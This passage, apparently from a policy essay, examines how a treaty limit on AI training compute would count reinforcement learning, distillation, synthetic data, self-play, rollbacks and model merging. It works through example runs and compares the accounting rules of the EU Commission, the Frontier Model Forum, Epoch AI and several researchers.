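Generation is also harder to observe. Cursor generates text on one group of machines and updates the weights on another. The first group does much the same work as machines that generate responses for customers. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by separating chips that run existing models from chips that train new ones, but a chip generating text for training could be doing both.

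Hardware-based estimates also need a different utilisation figure for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, because generating outputs uses chips less efficiently. At 10 per cent, the example run's cluster would need about five and a half days for the extra 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A rival that knew the dates but assumed the 40 per cent achieved in pre-training would estimate 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the post-training limit.

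### Post-training's share of compute

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Even for OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reasoning training probably used less than 10 per cent as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, its presumed base model. But Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, the two would be equal within months. Growth would then have to slow, because reasoning training would be using most of a developer's chips.

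Cursor's models provide the clearest public figures since then. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Post-training accounted for about three quarters of total compute for Composer 2 and, according to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), 85 per cent for Composer 2.5. These shares may be unusually high, since Cursor started from models that it had not pre-trained for the purpose. The largest developers may still use more compute for pre-training, but the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that these developers are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the public data on this thin. It is reasonable to think that post-training is now a large part of total compute at the frontier, and perhaps the majority for some models.

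Experts also disagree about how much an operation of reinforcement learning improves a model. Epoch AI argues that the improvement can be far greater than from another operation of pre-training. Scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 per cent for GPT-4o to 77 per cent for o1. Some of that gain came from o1 using more computation to answer each question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues nearly the opposite. On a long task with a simple pass or fail, a model may generate over a million tokens to learn less than one bit of information, so it learns perhaps a millionth as much per operation as in pre-training.

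Both arguments could be right, because a little information about which attempts succeed may be very valuable to a model that already has most of the relevant skills. But there is no agreed way to convert between the two kinds of training, so a treaty would do better to count their operations equally. The MIRI draft does so, and even its lower limit for post-training was generous by the standards of o1. A developer with Cursor's ratio of post-training to pre-training compute would reach the post-training limit with a base model of less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and would have a strong incentive to split the post-training into several runs or call it pre-training.

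## Should the compute behind distillation and synthetic data count?

Even a limit on all the training behind a set of weights doesn't count the compute used to train other models. The developer of the example run could have a larger model write part of the training data. The new model would then gain some of the larger model's abilities without containing any of its weights.

In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate a stronger one called the teacher. Epoch AI uses "distillation" for a particular method, in which the student learns to reproduce the scores the teacher computes for every token it might choose. These are more informative than the chosen token alone because they include the teacher's scores for the alternatives. Synthetic data is text that a model has written, so a student trained on it gets only the finished text. A model that writes training data for another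 is still a kind of teacher, and the accounting problem is much the same.

Suppose that half a trillion of the example run's 7 trillion training tokens came from a teacher with 50 billion active parameters. The developer had the teacher write a trillion tokens and threw half of them away. There are three costs:

- training the teacher, on 10 trillion tokens: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP;
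- running the teacher to write the data: 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 10^23 FLOP;
- training the student on all 7 trillion tokens: 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, as before.

Everyone counts the compute used to train the student. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total to 9.4 × 10^23, or 8.9 × 10^23 counting only the tokens the developer kept, so the run is legal either way. But training the teacher took three times the limit, so including that compute would make the run illegal.

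### How much a teacher contributes

Epoch AI argues that counting only the student's training underestimates the student's capabilities, because the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. It cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could come close to a model trained with 3 × 10^25. The ratio may not hold for modern models, which are far larger, but distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for example, distilled the two smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

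Synthetic data can also take a lot of compute to produce. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, with the stronger GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training. This is a relatively extreme case, but the same ratio would bring the example run to 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, over the limit.

Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a treaty counted that compute, some existing models would have higher totals than Epoch AI reports, and negotiators who based a limit on those estimates would make it slightly stricter than they realized.

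### Running the teacher

A recital to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards a model's cumulative compute. The European Commission applies this to private data, including discarded samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count because the developer had to make them all to get those ten. This seems right, since a developer who rejects nine samples in ten is using compute to get better data. If the developer of the example run had rejected tokens at that rate, it would have needed 5 trillion tokens from the teacher. The total would then be 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 8.9 × 10^23 if rejected tokens didn't count.

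*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop this requirement while it was drafting its guidelines. The paper argues that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mix, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind parts of a dataset. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that counts only the tokens used, but it is weaker against the Commission's rule, because a developer who counts every generated token doesn't need to know which ones were used. A developer that ran the teacher model itself should have a record of the model's size and how many tokens it generated.

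It is harder to say which generated data belongs to which model. The Commission does not count compute used for failed experiments in synthetic data generation if the developer discards the results. A developer that generates a trillion tokens and keeps 1 per cent therefore counts the compute for all of them, but one that keeps none counts nothing. Suppose the developer of the example run generated ten batches at 5 × 10^22 FLOP each and used two. The logs would look the same whether the other eight were failed experiments, which would make the total 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or rejected samples, which would make it 1.34 × 10^24.

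The Commission also leaves out the compute behind public synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. It is hard to see an alternative, as the web already contains a lot of text written by models, and nobody could work out how much compute was used to produce it. But a developer could exploit the exemption by publishing its own synthetic data shortly before training on it.

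In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles meant to close this kind of gap. The principles are also meant to reduce gaming, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and give consistent results across companies and countries. In general, they count everything upstream of the final system, including resources the developer bought. Free and open resources are exempt, except that the developer's own releases still count for six months. That should deter a company from publishing a dataset just to avoid counting it, though a government planning a large run might be willing to wait six months.

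Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a stored synthetic dataset does neither, because any developer could use the dataset to train any model. They compare such a dataset to text written by people, and point out that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital supports counting this compute.

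The difficulty of auditing is a serious problem, but reusability is a poor test of what compute a ban should count. A dataset improves a model just as much when other models could also learn from it. Human writing is also reusable and takes no compute to produce, but nobody can order a trillion tokens of it on a chosen subject and then discard half.

The test also gives an odd result for distillation. Erben and colleagues say that a teacher's scores count because they are specific to the model in training. They are specific if the teacher scores the student's own attempts. But if it scores a fixed body of text, the scores are the same for every student, and a developer with enough storage could save and reuse them. The scores would then be a reusable dataset, and the compute used to produce them would not count toward the total.

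### Training the teacher

Casper and colleagues consider distillation a loophole if the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count. A developer could train a large model, distil it into a small one and report only the small one's compute. They say the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models. However, the final guidelines, from July 2025, exclude the compute used to train them, even when a model is its own teacher and learns from its earlier output.

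The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. It counts separately trained models as one model only if the developer has combined them and trained the result. A teacher that only supplies text appears to fall outside this definition, as does the compute used to run it. Llama 4 Maverick is a less clear case because Meta "codistilled" it, meaning that student and teacher trained at the same time. Lawyers could disagree about whether that was joint training.

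For the example run, with its trillion tokens of private synthetic text, the rules give these totals:

| Rule | Added to the student's 8.4 × 10^23 | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, if the text is reusable | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Counting only the tokens used | 5 × 10^22 | 8.9 × 10^23 |
| European Commission | 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^23 |
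| Casper and colleagues | 10^23 for running the teacher and 3 × 10^24 for training it | 3.9 × 10^24 |

The last total assumes that the developer trained the teacher or paid for it. If the teacher were a free, open-weight model, its training would presumably be exempt and the total would fall to 9.4 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues give the best argument against counting a teacher's training. They say that even with complete records, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much of that training improved the student's data. Counting all of it toward the student's total seems excessive if the teacher wrote a small part of the data, as in the example run, but any smaller share would be arbitrary.

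Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students doesn't solve this. If the teacher in the example run had ten students, each one's share would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the run would total 1.24 × 10^24. With 60 students, the share would be 5 × 10^22 and the total 9.9 × 10^23. The developer could make its main model legal by using a little compute to train dozens of students that nobody needed. The first student would also be illegal until enough others existed. If the teacher's training counts at all, it has to count in full for every student, because the limit concerns what each model can do, not how much computation the world has performed.

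Because the treaty would ban new training runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a lawful teacher of that size would have to be an older model or one that officials had specially authorised. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would put every such student over the limit. The rule would therefore forbid developers to use any of the many older models above 10^24 FLOP as teachers. If negotiators want that result, they should write it as a prohibition, which would be much easier to apply than a rule that adds up compute.

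It isn't obvious that they should want this compute to count. Many of those models are already freely available, so a student model that only imitates one adds little new danger. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers used similar reasoning, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The draft treated distillation as one way of deriving a new model from a safe original, and let the developer skip repeating some safety measures if, among other conditions, the new model scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks.

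A chain of new teacher models is more worrying. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, use it to generate data for a second model of the same size, and use the second to generate data for a third. Every model would be within the limit, and no weights would pass between them, so even a cumulative limit would not add their compute together. It is uncertain how much each generation would gain. A model may learn little from data generated by an equally capable model, but the developer can also filter that data, for example by keeping only the mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. A treaty could address this by requiring developers to name their teacher models and letting officials prohibit the use of particular ones. Inspectors would then need to establish which model generated the data, but would not have to decide how much of its training compute to count toward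 the student's total.

### Reward models and other helpers

Developers also use auxiliary models, which help train another model without becoming part of it. A reward model, for example, scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that building one may require generating and processing millions of responses. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and a reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

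The Commission excludes the training of reward models but doesn't mention the compute used to run them. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and scoring attempts does contribute. If the example run's developer scored 3 × 10^11 tokens of attempts with a reward model as large as the student, the scoring would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as generating the attempts.

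When a teacher or reward model stays fixed, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run it. They also count the compute used to train it if it and the model being trained influence each other. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model imitates real data, such as photographs, while another learns to detect the imitations, and each improves in response to the other.

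Erben and colleagues also work through a realistic case, Tülu 405B, a large model from the research institute AllenAI. Tülu and several outside models answered a set of prompts, a stronger model graded the answers, and Tülu was trained to prefer the better answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues treat the answers and grades as reusable data and leave them out of the count. They include the final training and the work of a fixed earlier copy of Tülu that evaluated each pair. Together these took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training. The final training raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. At that scale, whether to count auxiliary models is unimportant, but it matters more when a developer does a large share of its training by reinforcement learning.

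### Data from another company or country

The compute behind synthetic data is much harder to count when the data is bought. The Commission makes no exception for private data that someone else generated, so its rule seems to cover purchases, and the rule of Casper and colleagues explicitly does. But the buyer may not know which model wrote the data, how large it was or how much the seller threw away. If the example run's half a trillion tokens came from a teacher with 50 billion active parameters, and the seller discarded nothing, generating them took 5 × 10^22 FLOP. With 400 billion active parameters, it took 4 × 10^23 and the run would total 1.24 × 10^24, so an honest buyer could break the treaty and have no way of finding out.

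Erben and colleagues point out that developers cannot measure computation on hardware they do not control, such as the chips that run a closed model customers use over the internet. A treaty could set a default amount of compute per token for data of unknown origin. If the default assumed a very large teacher model, buyers would press sellers for proof that the actual one was smaller. The default would be wrong in most cases, but both sides would know it before training began.

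Synthetic data is also far easier to smuggle across borders than the chips that produced it. Half a trillion tokens of ordinary text take up roughly two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

A teacher model in one country could generate the data used to train a student model in another. Under the MIRI draft, each state is responsible for the training runs on its own territory. The first country would only be running an existing model, which the draft permits, and the second would be conducting a training run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal if inspectors approve it. The draft's article on restricted research forbids states to assist or fund prohibited work elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues explain that this is meant to cover activities split between countries. The article on training has no similar provision. If the teacher model were in a country outside the treaty, there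 might also be no inspectors able to determine how much data it had generated.

For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give inspectors access to all the training data and code, and inspectors can ask for further documents. They could therefore ask where the synthetic text came from, but the draft has no rule for what to do with the answer. Generating data with an already trained teacher model doesn't optimise any parameters, so on the plainest reading of the draft's definitions, it isn't part of a training run and its compute doesn't count.

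A rival who disliked this result could use two other provisions of the draft. One limits runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and officials could leave distillation off that list. The other restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". But a government would have difficulty proving that evasion was the purpose, because developers have a good commercial reason to distil models, since small ones are faster and cheaper to run.

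### Self-play

In self-play, a model generates its own training data by competing against itself. The largest known gap between the compute used to generate data and the compute used to train on it may be in AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying human games. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, and the search results became training examples. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1.

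They count both because, in their view, the games depended on the program's strength at that moment and would be worth much less for training a different model. This is the right result, but a developer could get around the argument by saving the games, showing that another model learned something from them, and claiming that they were a reusable dataset. At AlphaGo Zero's ratio, that would remove 99.8 per cent of the compute from the total.

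If someone trained a general-purpose model this way with 10^24 FLOP in all, the updates to its weights would account for only about 1.9 × 10^21. If only those updates counted, the run would be below even the declaration threshold, so nobody would have to report it and the list of approved techniques would not apply. A run whose updates reached the limit of 10^24 would involve another 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP of play. Current language models use much less compute to generate text than AlphaGo Zero used to choose moves, but developers are starting to use self-play with them too, and the ratio of play to updates would rise if they added extensive search.

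The MIRI draft names "iterative self-play" as a kind of training run but doesn't specify whether the run includes playing the games or only updating the model. An arbitrator would probably count the games, as with the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning, because the reference to self-play would mean little otherwise. But a developer could play the games on separate machines with a saved checkpoint and argue that this was only using an existing model. The definition of a training run should include generating data for the run, regardless of which model generates the data, or where or when.

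## Do failed runs, restarts and merged checkpoints count?

Developers do a great deal of training that leaves nothing in the finished model. Before the main run, they run smaller exploratory experiments to test ideas and choose settings. Sometimes they start a full-scale run and abandon it because it is going badly. During the run that produces the model, they may roll back, which means reloading an earlier checkpoint and repeating part of the work. Developers also merge weights from several runs into one model. A counting rule has to deal with all of these cases.

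### Experiments and abandoned runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on other work, including basic research, synthetic data and experiments on how methods scale up. Some of this work, which developers call "derisking runs", prepares directly for a particular model.

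A smaller project had a lower ratio. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models, trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. Experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the company's own account. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* also describes restarting a training run after a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training on those tokens took 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, above the declaration threshold in the MIRI draft.

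If the developer of the example run used half as much compute on experiments as on the run itself, counting the experiments would raise its total from 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. At OpenAI's ratio, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24, taking spending as a rough guide to operations. Negotiators who wanted to count experiments could raise the limit to allow for them, but these ratios differ so much that no single adjustment would suit every developer.

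Most guidance excludes experiments. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues would count only the final training run. They consider such work a contribution to the field in general, like the published research that every developer draws on. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training.

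The best argument for excluding experiments from the count is that if the limit stands in for capability, two identical models should have the same total. One developer might find a good setting through a hundred experiments, and another might read about it and train the same model without running any. Epoch AI makes the related point that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

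Casper and colleagues would count the whole project. They point out that developers often train a model, evaluate it and train it again until it meets their specifications, or train several models with different setups and keep the best. The developer needed the rejected models to arrive at the final one, even though they are not part of it. Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of oversight. They concede that some basic research will be hard to assign to any one model, and propose that developers justify their choices in an itemised report that others can audit.

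The Commission's rule that discarded synthetic data counts gives this view some support. A developer that completes ten full training runs and keeps the best model makes a similar selection, but the guidelines don't make clear whether the other nine runs count. The words "learnt by humans" also cause difficulty when developers use software to search for the best hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. If a program runs the trials and applies the result, it is hard to say that a human learnt anything.

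The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed an earlier, simpler version of the rule, which left out all compute used before the large pre-training run, including smaller test runs and hyperparameter tuning. This version would have been easier to check, because it depended on when compute was used rather than on what it contributed to the model. But it didn't cover a large run that the developer abandoned and restarted, and it would have given developers a reason to argue about when the large run began.

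Scher and colleagues, by contrast, define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Suppose the developer of the example run first ran 60 trials of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Every trial is below the declaration threshold, but if the search counts as a single run, it took 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP and needed approval. The draft leaves open whether the search also counts as part of the example run. If it does, the total is 1.38 × 10^24 FLOP and the run is illegal.

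Excluding failed runs also creates an opportunity for fraud. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, report the run as a failure, and secretly use its last checkpoint to start a "new" run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The declared total would be legal, but the model would have been trained with 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can prove that every copy of a checkpoint has been deleted, so inspectors would have to check where the new run started. The MIRI draft lets officials ask for checkpoints of any monitored run, which they could use to confirm that the weights began as random numbers.

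It seems best to leave experiments and abandoned runs out of the final model's total but apply the limit to each of them separately. The MIRI draft already applies its limit this way, because it bans runs rather than finished models. A run that passed 10^24 FLOP would be a violation even if the model turned out to be useless and the developer deleted it. This is sensible because an outsider can't tell whether a model is useless or the developer only says it is.

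### Rolled-back segments

Long training runs often go wrong. A chip fails, the model's error rate suddenly jumps, or an engineer discovers corrupt data. The developer then reloads a checkpoint from before the problem and continues from there. The training done after that checkpoint is lost, so it lengthens the run without adding anything to the model.

Suppose a fault in the example run went unnoticed for 33 hours, and the developer rolled back and repeated 400 billion tokens of training. The repeated training took another 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

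None of the main guidance clearly covers training steps that are lost when a run crashes and the developer restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches applies well enough, because the final weights contain nothing from the lost steps. But its brief is about versions that developers experiment with, not steps lost to a crash. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches and include the final training run, and the lost steps could fall under either rule. Their test is whether a computation directly updates the final model's parameters. The lost steps did update the parameters of the model in training, until the developer reloaded the earlier ones.

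The European Commission's guidelines could support either counting or excluding training steps lost in a rollback. Their general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the lost steps contributed nothing. The guidelines also exclude recomputed activations, another kind of repeated arithmetic. They don't mention rollbacks, but they present their exclusions as examples, so a lawyer could argue that rollbacks are similar enough to exclude too.

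The Commission's formulas suggest that all of this compute counts. The hardware-based formula covers the chips' "total duration of use", and the architecture-based one covers every forward pass made during training. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and all 164 passes count. But each of those passes affected the weights, so the example doesn't settle the question. The answer may depend on the method, which the Commission lets developers choose. A developer who calculates compute from the parameter count and the 7 trillion tokens in the training plan gets 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while one who counts all the chips' working time gets 8.88 × 10^23.

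By this point the example run has several disputed additions. Reinforcement learning took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which happens to equal the repeated segment, and running the teacher model to write synthetic data took 10^23. The totals are:

| Rule | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, without the lost steps | The steps that survive in the pre-trained weights | 8.4 × 10^23 |
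| Erben and colleagues, treating the lost steps as a discarded branch | Also reinforcement learning | 8.88 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, if rollbacks are exempt | Also the teacher's work on synthetic data | 9.88 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, if rollbacks count | Also the repeated segment | 10.36 × 10^23 |

Only the last total exceeds the 10^24 limit, by 3.6 per cent. The MIRI draft counts the operations done in each run, so the lost steps would probably count, but pre-training would still come to only 8.88 × 10^23 and be legal.

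There is a good case for exempting rollbacks. Without an exemption, a developer could break the treaty through bad luck, while a luckier competitor made exactly the same model and stayed within the limit. A developer close to the limit would also be reluctant to go back and fix a fault, including one that made the model less safe.

On the other hand, exempting discarded computation would let developers use rollbacks to improve a model. A developer could continue training from one checkpoint in five different ways, keep the best result and report the other four as faults. Inspectors measuring the chips would also see all the computation, and would have to rely on the developer's records to subtract the exempt part.

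It would be better to count rollbacks, because developers can plan for them. On the example run's cluster, a developer who saved a checkpoint every hour would lose at most about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a crash. Faults that go unnoticed for longer waste more compute, but a developer can leave room under the threshold for one or two. The MIRI draft's procedure for small changes to training would also help with record-keeping. Officials approve a set of changes in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes. If rollbacks were among them, inspectors would learn of each one when it happened rather than during a dispute.

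Erben and colleagues would avoid many such questions by not requiring developers to track minor operations in detail if together they use less than 20 per cent of total compute. That is workable for a reporting duty. But 20 per cent of the example run's pre-training compute is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the gap between its pre-training compute and the limit.

### Averaging checkpoints and merging models

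Combining weights makes it easy to count the same training twice. The simplest case is checkpoint averaging, in which a developer averages each parameter across several checkpoints from one run. This often produces a model that performs better on unfamiliar inputs. Each checkpoint includes all the training before it. If the developer of the example run averaged the last ten, the total would still be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but adding up the ten checkpoints' separate totals would give around 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the compute added between one checkpoint and the next.

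Developers also average models from different runs, a technique sometimes called a model soup. Usually these models are branches of one base model, each with further training on different data. Suppose a base took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer trained three branches from it, for mathematics, programming and languages, at 10^23 each. There are three ways to count the merged model:

- the base once, plus every branch: 9 × 10^23 FLOP;
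- the largest single model, meaning the base and one branch: 7 × 10^23;
- the three models' full totals added together: 2.1 × 10^24.

Erben and colleagues recommend the first. The third mistakenly counts the base model's compute three times, an error a rival could easily make if it knew only the three models' totals. The European Commission includes the compute used to train all the combined weights. It doesn't mention shared bases, but presumably it wouldn't count the same operation twice.

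Even the first method probably overstates what merging achieves. Erben and colleagues note that a merged model's capabilities don't grow in proportion to the compute used to train it, and they worry that thresholds will discourage a useful technique that is already standard at some companies. The first method also gives abrupt results when a developer merges only some of its branches. If the developer trained five branches and merged the best three, the total is 9 × 10^23 without the rejected branches and 1.1 × 10^24 with them.

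Merging is also nearly impossible to observe. Averaging ten models of 20 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The MIRI draft has no rule about merging, and since averaging isn't a method of search or learning, it is probably not a training run under the draft's definition. Developers in several countries could each train a branch legally and then exchange the weights. Unlike a series of post-training runs, the branches could all train at the same time. Inspectors would have to ask about plans for merging when they approved each branch, because there would be no later run to approve.

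### Building a mixture of experts from existing models

A developer can also combine several trained models without averaging them, by using their corresponding blocks as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and adding a router. The developer then trains the combined model further so that the router sends each token to suitable experts and the blocks adapt to one another.

The European Commission's consultation paper named model merging and said the compute used to train the original models should count. The final guidelines no longer name it, but they apply the same rule to any model that incorporates existing weights, even if only as a starting point. The Frontier Model Forum appears to agree. When developers combine separately trained models and train the result, it treats them as one model "with all the resulting computation". If the models work together but are not trained together,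 such as a chatbot and a safety filter, it treats them as separate models with separate totals.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission's rule. They consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. The Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. They suggest counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP and puts the combined model exactly at the threshold before any further training.

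They argue that such a model draws on capabilities its components already had and does not necessarily gain new ones. They compare it to an ensemble, in which a program chooses between the answers of separate models. The comparison is weak because the members of an ensemble keep their own weights, while a mixture of experts is normally trained further as a single model. Their advice is also hard to reconcile with their other rules. They would add up the unique compute of merged models, and of separate text and image models that a developer fuses. The same ten models, if they shared no base, would therefore count as 10^26 FLOP when averaged and 10^25 when installed as experts.

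Erben and colleagues prefer, as a practical default, to count only the compute used for the largest component of a combined model. They recognise that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that this would become common or be an efficient use of compute. If developers did exploit the rule, regulators might have to add up the compute of all the components instead.

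That may be a reasonable risk under the AI Act, where hiding compute saves a developer paperwork, but under a ban it lets the developer build a model that would otherwise be illegal. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, combine them and train the result with another 9 × 10^22. The total is 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting only the largest component and the joint training gives 9.9 × 10^23, just within the limit. The models would already exist by the time regulators had evidence of the practice.

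The total could be lower still if the developer downloaded the components. Casper and colleagues exempt free, open models from other developers, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much compute those models took, and partly because anyone can already use them. Only the 9 × 10^22 FLOP of joint training would then count. But the second reason doesn't apply to the combined model, which nobody had before.

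Adding up the training compute of a merged model's components overstates its capability when they have learnt much the same things. Counting only the largest component's compute understates it when they have learnt different things. A ban should use the sum, with any shared base counted once, because an overestimate blocks some useful models while an underestimate permits dangerous ones. An arbitrator could also calculate the sum from training records, without judging how much each component contributed.

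However, the sum should leave out training from before the treaty. Otherwise, someone who downloaded two old models of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each and averaged them on a home computer would have made an illegal model without doing any training. Joint training of older models should be subject to the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft sets for post-training.

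## How large is the error in an honest estimate?

Two governments that agree on how to count every rollback and merged model could still arrive at different totals, because no meter records a run's operations and developers have to calculate the total from other quantities. Erben and colleagues warn that both standard methods give only an approximation. A chip's driver software, or the compiler that translates the training code, can also change the number of operations. The example run's pre-training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the short formula, so an estimate 20 per cent higher would put it over the limit of 10^24.

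### Chips and time

Developers know how many chips they have, but the number working on a run can change from week to week. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for Beam's main reinforcement learning. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 generated attempts. If the total stayed constant, the number updating the model varied between about 1,600 and 2,100, so a count from one week could be 30 per cent too high for another. The European Commission's remedy is to apply the hardware-based formula separately to each period in which the number of chips stayed the same, then add up the results.

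Lost time varies even more between runs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1 per cent. Beam lost 23 per cent of its pre-training time. If the example run's utilisation of 40 per cent described only the hours when training went smoothly, the total would be 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP with Llama's losses and 6.5 × 10^23 with Beam's.

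A developer can find its losses in its logs, but the logs become unwieldy on large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

### Peak speed

An estimate can get peak speed wrong by a factor of two even though the manufacturer publishes it. Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 GB200 chips works out to 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip, but it applies only to the sparse mode, which skips zeros. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that the speed for ordinary dense arithmetic is half that. Mistakenly using the sparse figure for the example run's chips would double its total to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

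Analysts also need to count operations the same way chip manufacturers do. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group calculates training compute, counts the pair as two operations because manufacturers usually do when they state a chip's speed. An analyst who counted it as one would halve the architecture-based estimate and leave the hardware-based one unchanged.

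### Utilisation

Utilisation is the input most likely to determine whether a close case falls above or below the limit. At 40 per cent, the example run's pre-training comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 48 per cent it comes to 1.01 × 10^24. The run crosses the limit at about 47.6 per cent.

Monitoring tools for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most developers use for training) report a figure labelled "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, was executing. This differs from the share of peak arithmetic speed, because a chip that spent a whole second moving data would score 100 per cent even if it did almost no arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) also notes that when memory is the bottleneck, the percentage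 can stay high while the share of peak arithmetic speed falls. If an inspector put a reading of 98 per cent for the example run into the formula, the total would be 2.1 × 10^24, more than twice the limit.

Compute is also harder to estimate when several jobs share a chip, because the tools give one figure for the whole chip. Erben and colleagues report that there is currently no way to measure each job's utilisation separately. If the jobs use different number formats, it is also unclear which peak speed applies. They recommend using the peak for the shortest format, accepting that this may overestimate the total. For a 16-bit training run that shared its chips with an 8-bit chatbot, this would double the estimate, and the chatbot's work would still need to be subtracted. Erben and colleagues expect such sharing to be rare in the largest runs because it complicates managing the chips' memory.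 A treaty could rule it out by requiring that no other jobs run on the chips used for a declared run.

Counters built into the chips give a better measurement. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Nvidia that multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits are busy by the chip's actual clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. The clock speed matters because chips slow down to limit heat and power use. An H100 that multiplied large matrices continuously ran at an average of 1,352 megahertz, although its published peak is based on 1,830. If the example run's chips ran at that speed and their circuits were busy for 54 per cent of cycles, the true utilisation would be 40 per cent. An inspector who left out the clock speed would calculate 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP.

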